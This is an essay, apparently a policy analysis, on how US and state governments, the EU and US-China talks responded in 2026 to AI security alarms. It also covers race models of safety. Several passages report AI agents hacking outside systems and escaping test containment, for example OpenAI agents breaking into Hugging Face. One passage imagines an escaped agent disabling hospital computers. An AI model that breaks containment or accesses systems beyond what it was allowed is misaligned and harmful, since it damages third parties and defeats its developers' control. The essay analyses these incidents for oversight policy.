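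In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the risks that their companies' products posed to humanity. Members of Congress from both parties responded with new proposals and renewed pressure for old ones. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models and assess risks including loss of control. They cited the incidents with AI agents and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

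Solender observes that the two parties now cooperate mainly in crises, and gives examples from 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. This time the reaction produced bills but no law before the November elections. The Senate blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to speed up a bill requiring an emergency shutoff in advanced AI systems (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*). On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his AI Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can stop. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. This account comes from Warner's office, by way of Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*.

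An objection to unanimous consent does not show that a majority of the Senate opposed Warner's bill. Cruz was working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled. Earlier that month, Senate negotiators had drafted terms that went much further than any of the year's other steps. The terms included a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to stop a release, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

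Among the opponents, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a halt to development would cost the country its lead over China, and that companies worried about speed could slow down on their own. Trump called the fears a hoax and argued that new law was unnecessary, writing, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Hawley partly agreed that the government was already doing some testing, but he wanted a law so that the testing would continue, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

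It is too early to call the autumn's delay a final failure. Congress took more than two years after the Monongah explosion to create the Bureau of Mines.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, the same day Cruz blocked the bill, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though the White House later listed SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft did not sign, nor did Amazon, whose researchers had prompted the June shutdown.

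The signers agreed to four layers of control for the most capable models:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

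The controls are supposed to cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The last item is the only federal commitment of the year aimed directly at accidents. Three of the six signers had already disclosed such accidents, so those are a more likely cause than the alarm over Mythos.

The upper layers address a weakness of internal controls, since executives can overrule a safety team that finds a problem. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An auditor who reported to the board might have made those warnings harder to ignore.

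But the Accord created no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become laws or regulations.

At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold the first meeting of its board committee on the Accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the White House's explanation that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

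The dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promise, which was hard with the September text, but the companies still decide the substance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors arrive a month before the standards are due, that each company writes its own standards, and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could truthfully report that a company met its standards even if those standards were low. The Ordnance Department's labor standards of 1917 depended on persuasion in much the same way, but they came from the customer, whereas here the suppliers set their own.

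### A license or self-policing?

Conner and Basu describe different parts of the same policy. Conner, writing about the review of models before release, calls the federal system "de facto" licensing. Basu, writing about what companies do inside their own laboratories, describes the Accord as industry self-regulation.

The case for calling the review a license rests on what happened to companies without one. No law requires a developer to submit a model, but in June the government showed that it could take models off the market within a day. A developer deciding whether to take part will remember that and know that officials help choose its early customers. It may also want government contracts. If declining a voluntary review is likely to bring a mandatory order, the review works like a license.

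The threat of a shutdown gives companies a stronger reason to accept a review than the durations alone suggest. The review can last 30 days and the shutdown lasted only 18, but a developer can keep preparing a release during a review, while a shutdown cuts off customers who already depend on the product. Anthropic also could not have known on June 12 that the order would end in 18 days.

The term "de facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies, but it overstates how dependable the system is. A real license has rules that a company can read, a decision it can appeal and a penalty for going ahead without permission. The White House denies that it approves releases, and its own order disclaims any licensing power. The export order's legal basis is also disputed, so a company that went to court might have won. A company on good terms with officials might face little scrutiny,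 and Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that passing the process depends at least as much on government relations as on safety.

They also point out that the threat of a sudden ban can give companies a reason to hide dangers. If a developer discovers that its next model can help design a biological weapon, and no law requires it to report this, its executives may keep quiet to avoid a ban. A predictable rule that required reporting and set milder remedies would give them less reason to do so.

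The administration used compulsion to address the danger from attackers but left accidents mostly to the companies, which choose and pay their own auditors and risk only embarrassment if they miss a deadline. One reason may be that existing law made it much easier to act against attackers. The government had an export statute it could at least try to apply to foreign users, but no comparable statute on whether a model obeys its developer.

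### Laws passed without an alarm

California and New York had already passed laws on the most capable models without a war or security emergency prompting them. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the Accord. Since January 2026, the act has required large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

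New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, the day after the Accord's first deadline.

Unlike the Accord, these laws can be enforced in court. But neither law lets a state block a release in advance, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay a $1 million fine. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so many of the testing accidents of 2026 would probably fall outside that part of the definition.

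The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes heavier duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to impose the fines a year later.

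The Act also shows that peacetime laws can weaken before they take effect. Its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, and postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards they needed to comply were late. The delay did not apply to the testing duties for the most capable models, because the postponed rules concern how organizations use AI in particular settings.

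The European law took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while Executive Order 14409 came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The alarm clearly made Washington act faster, but it issued only a request, while the slower lawmakers in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels imposed duties with penalties.

Federal action could also undo some of those duties. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026). A House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. The Senate draft that includes a power to block models would also override state laws. Whether replacing state laws would make people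 safer depends on the federal standard. A real power to stop dangerous releases might be an improvement on California's reporting rule, but the Accord would not be. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to do the work in public, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

### The five questions applied

The same questions that sorted the wartime cases can be put to the measures of 2026, with California's law included for comparison.

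| Measure | Hazard and remedy known before? | Earlier efforts failed? | Security agency or power? | Enforced? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Order 14409 | Yes | Partly | Yes, the NSA | Informal pressure only | A president can revoke it |
| Export license order | Hazard yes, but it brought no safety remedy | No | Yes, export control law | Yes | 18 days |
| Accord and its deadlines | Yes | Yes | No | No | Too early to tell |
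| Kennedy and Warner bills | Yes | Yes | No | Never in force | Did not pass in September |
| California's law | Yes | Yes, in 2024 | No | State fines available | In force since January 2026 |

Testing models before release was a known remedy well before Mythos, so the review passes the first question easily. The second is harder to answer because the voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had survived the change of president, although Trump had revoked the mandatory rule. Mythos therefore revived part of an abandoned policy and strengthened an existing practice. This is evidence that a security alarm can change the minds of officials who oppose regulation, but weaker evidence that the alarm produced something ordinary politics could not, because two states had passed stricter laws without such an alarm.

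Although the export order had the strongest enforcement, it was a security measure meant to keep a tool away from attackers rather than a safety reform. It may have pushed Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, but the government did not require other developers to do the same.

The Accord's content is closer to a safety requirement, but it is less binding. It deals with accidents and includes outside auditing, an old proposal that no federal law had imposed. But it did not rely on a security agency or an emergency power, and its wording on unintended hacking followed disclosures of accidents. It resembles the reform that followed Monongah more than any wartime order, because publicity about accidents led the government to act without giving anyone the power to enforce the result.

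Wartime rules usually lasted because an ordinary statute backed them and a permanent agency carried them out. None of the federal measures of 2026 has both yet. The NSA is permanent, but its role in reviewing models depends on an executive order, as Biden's short-lived reporting rule did.

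## Would a larger AI security crisis speed up safety requirements or erode them?

The alarms of 2026 concerned hacking tools and laboratory accidents. A deadly attack or a war with China would put far more pressure on officials. There are serious arguments both that such a crisis would speed up safety requirements and that it would erode them.

### The case for faster rules

Optimists can point to conditions that helped reformers in the world wars. The state would become a major buyer of AI, would need systems that work, and would already have legal powers and draft rules.

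The argument is weakest where it relies on the state's position as a buyer. A shell factory in 1918 might have had no other customer, but AI companies sell to businesses and consumers around the world. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms knowing that it could lose the business. In a war, the government might gain more leverage from chips than from contracts. Every developer needs huge numbers of chips, and if they became scarce, officials could use the Defense Production Act to put some orders ahead of others. Safety conditions on the chip supply would apply even to a company that sold nothing to the government.

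Most of the existing legal powers were not designed for safety. The June export order took two models offline, but the Commerce Department had no comparable power to make them safer. Draft rules also exist, including the Senate bills of 2026, and California already requires incident reports.

A drafted safety rule helps only if it contains a remedy that works. Mine engineers could calculate how much rock dust would stop an explosion, but nobody yet knows what test score would guarantee that a model stays under its developer's control. An emergency could quickly impose practices that already exist, such as isolating models during tests, reporting incidents and hiring outside auditors. Alignment still needs research, which a federal order can fund but not replace.

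### Do safeguards make a model more useful in war?

A military at war does need reliable systems, but only some safeguards make a model more useful to it.

| Safeguard | Effect on military usefulness | Likely fate in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in unfamiliar conditions | Raises it, because commanders can predict what the model will do | Stays, if there is time |
| Protection against hijacking | Raises it, because an enemy will try | Stays |
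| Ability to monitor and stop a model | Usually raises it | Stays, under military control |
| Human approval of each attack | Prevents some mistakes but slows the response | Disputed |
| Refusing to help with weapons or hacking | Lowers it for authorized staff | Goes for them, stays for the public |
| Supplier's limits on use | Lowers it | Goes |
| Long testing before release | Lowers it at first | Shrinks |

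A crisis would probably strengthen the safeguards that protect the user and weaken those that restrain the user. The White House memorandum of June 2026 on military AI already roughly follows this division, since it requires controllable models but denies suppliers the power to switch them off.

The same choice arose with nuclear weapons. A lock that needs a secret code makes an unauthorized launch less likely, but it adds a step that could fail in a war. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons so that they could still act if communications failed, although he knew this made an unintended war more likely.

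Military demand would also not address dangers that arise before a model reaches the military, such as the testing accidents of 2026. An army can examine the finished product thoroughly without learning how well the developer isolated the prototype.

### The case for erosion

Pessimists expect a rival's progress to set the deadline, harms to appear late or in secret, and officials to treat safety as delay. The last of these is already common. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes Vice President Vance's warning that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and OpenAI's description of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

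Abiri rejects the three assumptions he thinks this belief rests on. The first is that a lead will last, but the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. The second is that rules slow companies down, but he says clear rules can reduce uncertainty about liability and attract investment. The third is that unregulated speed makes a country safer, but the same dangerous abilities soon reach its enemies.

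His point about short leads is a good argument against hopes of lasting dominance. It is weaker in wartime, because an army that is a few months ahead during the decisive battle may not care that it would have lost its lead by the following year. His point about costs applies better to a duty to report accidents than to a long hold on every release.

Some AI harms appear at once. A company usually notices a break-in, so the benefits of isolating test models more strongly show up soon. Other harms could stay hidden, because a model with a subtle flaw might behave well for months until an unusual situation exposed it. If a model misidentifies a target in a classified operation, the public may never find out.

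### A race between two developers

Whether a rival would set the pace depends on how strongly competition rewards cutting corners on safety. Many mathematical models of this incentive build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

Suppose two developers race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and neither knows its own level or its rival's. Each chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A developer's score is its capability minus its safety, and the higher score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

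Each developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward the rival. At an enmity of 1, a developer considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1 and both rivals start with a safety level of 0.9. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning and a 45 percent chance of winning without a disaster. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, those chances rise to 59.5 percent and 47.6 percent. Both rivals therefore have a reason to cut safety.

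Both sides stop cutting safety at 0.5, where each has a 25 percent chance of winning safely. If one side alone cut to 0.4, its chance would fall to 23.8 percent, and if it rose to 0.6, its chance would fall to 24.3 percent, so neither has a reason to change. The risk of disaster is 50 percent. Agreeing on complete safety would have removed that risk and given each side a 50 percent chance of winning.

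The general formula is:

safety = range of capability ÷ (number of developers × enmity)

Adding a third developer lowers safety to one-third and raises the risk to 67 percent. Halving the enmity between two developers raises safety to its maximum of 1, which eliminates the risk.

More information can increase the risk. If each developer knows its own capability but not its rival's, the risk in this example rises from 50 to 67 percent. If each knows both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival can keep a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, because the rival gains nothing by losing safely and will drop every precaution to catch up.

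A war would raise enmity, which never makes anyone safer in this model. But the model also assumes that every precaution reduces speed and that nobody can enforce a rule. It fits a delay in releasing an AI system much better than protection against hijacking, which an army would want even without a rival.

### What later models changed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In the 2013 model the higher score always wins, while in theirs it only improves the odds:

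chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is about 2.718, and m is "decisiveness", or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is 52 percent if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50. When m is low, cutting corners barely improves a developer's odds, so developers take fewer risks.

Knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer than knowing only one's own, unless the race is very decisive. In one high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open information starts to make the race more dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6. Open information can show a country that it is too far behind to bother racing, but it can also show that the contest is close.

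The missile buildup of the 1950s shows how secrecy can speed up a race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his missile program without demonstrating it, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind and rushed to build more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But this example concerns the number of weapons, so it provides little evidence about whether engineers skipped safety work.

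The second-place country's position also matters. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard with little chance of winning, or with only moderate hostility toward the leader, waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. A capable laggard that is very hostile toward the leader uses it before catching up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave this way. Participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, though the disaster they risked was only part of a game.

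Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can encourage people to use riskier versions of it, which cancels some or all of the benefit. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an online version of a related model, gives the example of companies responding to a cheap breakthrough in alignment by deploying systems just as risky as before. Likewise, a general who trusts an AI model more may give it more dangerous work.

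The most recent of these models, from the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), concerns companies rather than countries. It covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan assumes that three racing companies get through that period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the model, a common limit on the share of computing power spent on making AI more capable would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent.

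Even if every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research, instead of the 5 percent Gan assumes, a 54 percent risk would remain. Gan expects that the White House Accord's audits won't slow the race because they set no limit on speed.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, so they are not predictions. The calculation also includes only the companies' gains and losses, leaving out, for example, patients who would wait four years longer for a new drug. And a common rule has to bind every company, because Gan finds that if one slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

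The same problem arises between countries, where no government can impose the rule on the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable.

### Three kinds of crisis

The effect on safety would depend on what kind of crisis came.

| Crisis | Rules it would favor | What it would weaken | Closest precedents |
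|---|---|---|---|
| Accident at home | Incident reports, isolation of models in testing, outside investigations | Little, unless officials overreact | Monongah, Centralia |
| Attack by an adversary using AI | Guards on model weights, checks on staff and customers, tests for hacking and bioweapons | Open-weight releases, outside scrutiny | Anthrax letters, chemical plants |
| Open war between major powers | Reliability tests for military systems, priority for military computing | Suppliers' limits on use, long tests, public criticism | Munitions hours, shipyard asbestos |

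A domestic AI accident is the kind of crisis most likely to produce rules against accidents. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and disables the computers of a large hospital group for a week. There would be no enemy to blame or battle to win, and the victims could describe what happened to them. Lawmakers would ask why the company had not contained the agent and why nobody had warned the hospitals.

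A smaller crisis occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed a serious containment failure of its own within weeks, so the problem was not limited to companies under commercial pressure. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports had proven insufficient. Before the next major incident, he wanted mandatory reporting, a power to investigate serious incidents, and better information about how companies use models internally.

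Even after a larger accident, the company would know the facts first, and Congress might create an agency that can study accidents but not prevent them, as it did after the 1907 Monongah mine disaster.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals an American model and uses it to black out several cities. The government's obvious response would be to try to prevent another theft. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) already argues that the government should treat the security of AI companies as a national security responsibility, and an attack would make that argument much easier to win.

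Some security measures would prevent accidents too. Making a model's weights difficult to copy would hinder both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself. But guards around data centers could reduce the pressure for better testing, as fences around chemical plants reduced the pressure for safer chemistry.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect intelligence agencies and the military to take over if civilian agencies can't respond. They think these agencies favor secrecy and central control, and would easily persuade political leaders to restrict open-weight models. They also warn that a biological attack would be harder to prepare for than hacking. Programmers can fix many software flaws in weeks, but vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer, so a brief review before a model's release would not leave enough time to prepare. Some safeguards already exist, such as checking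 orders for synthetic DNA, and an attack might finally make them mandatory.

**Open war.** If the United States and China fought over Taiwan and the supply of advanced chips stopped, the government would have to ration computing power. Capability research, safety research and ordinary customers all draw on the same chips, as Gan's model assumes, so safety research would compete with military work. Officials who expected a short war would probably cut safety research, long tests and suppliers' limits on use. AI employees disagreed publicly in September 2026, but security clearances might keep engineers from doing so during a war.

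A long war might bring some rules back. If soldiers died because a model failed in bad weather or an enemy hijacked it, the army would have the same reason to demand better testing as the Ministry of Munitions had for studying fatigue. But a flaw in a widely used model could appear in thousands of places on the same day, so the government might have much less time to correct its mistake than Britain had to correct munitions workers' hours.

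Officials may not know at first whether a crisis is an accident or an attack, for example when a malfunctioning AI agent shuts down a power station. The first explanation they believe could determine whether they investigate a company or retaliate against a country, and whether the new rules aim to prevent accidents or to defend against enemies.

### What to prepare beforehand

Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that a government without prepared options will overreact to the next alarm or be unable to react at all. They propose expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation now and writing tests for open-weight models in advance. Wartime evidence supports their argument, because governments in a hurry usually adopted remedies that someone had already developed.

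Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that the government should spend heavily on its ability to regulate AI but avoid strict rules for now. Their reasons are that AI might transform society within ten years, nobody knows what its risks and benefits will be, its military uses make some government oversight inevitable, and competent institutions take years to build. They would fund a measure even if there were a 95 percent chance that the money would be wasted, because a 5 percent chance of making so large a change go better would justify the spending.

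They argue against strict rules now because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of that law obsolete. They also point out that a government that waits too long may regulate more harshly and less competently.

The plan's weakness is that it relies on officials using their new abilities well. Officials can use a flexible power to protect the public or to punish a company they dislike, and the June shutdown rested on a flexible reading of export law. Preparation also does nothing about accidents that happen before officials decide to act, unless it includes a duty to report them.

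Rasser would put more of the system into law. The agency he proposes would review the security risks of every company's most capable models under the same process. It would have its own emergency powers, enough money to hire experts, and safeguards against industry influence. Eventually, agreements with allies would let each country accept the others' reviews. Critics would say companies or politicians would capture such an agency. He answers that the June shutdown was already a kind of capture, since the government acted on one company's unverified claim about another.

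The agency Rasser proposes would help most after an attack, because his proposal concerns security. Unless Congress also gave it authority over accidents, it could do little about a model that escaped on its own. Even then, it might not cover the military, which Congress could exempt in a war.

The investor Marc Andreessen opposes regulation and, like Sacks, dismisses most of these dangers as hypothetical. Opponents are right that a country slowing down alone could fall behind, and that a rule based on a poor understanding of a risk can do harm. Abiri thinks the race makes strong rules more urgent, while Winter and Bullock think most strict rules can wait. These disagreements matter much more for rules that delay a release than for incident reporting, which doesn't require a company to slow down. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that people who want less regulation should help prepare limited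 measures, because an unprepared government may shut a model down.

### Talks between rivals

The United States and China have tried to discuss AI safety while competing to lead the technology. Their officials first met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

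A security scare helped revive official AI talks between the U.S. and China. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted discussions of an emergency channel. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, a Tsinghua University researcher who argues for practical cooperation alongside competition, called it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official AI talks.

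*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first session in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. During Xi's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

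Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules on AI, and Xi asked for cooperation on safety and for humans to keep control of the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

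The incident channel is the more promising of the two agreements. If an American company's agent escaped and damaged a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. Under the race models, neither country has a strong reason to refuse the channel, because it doesn't slow their research, but both may have a reason to use it selectively. Reporting that a model broke into a bank also reveals that the model has that ability, so each government may prefer to hide its most serious incidents.

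Keeping humans involved slows military decisions, and neither government can easily check whether the other does it. "Human involvement" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that a general switched on an automatic system the week before. Under wartime pressure, both governments would have reason to choose the looser meaning.

*The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a stronger kind of agreement. The laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, so both benefit from keeping the deal. When the prize for winning is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. American policy is moving away from this kind of sharing. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the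 United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.
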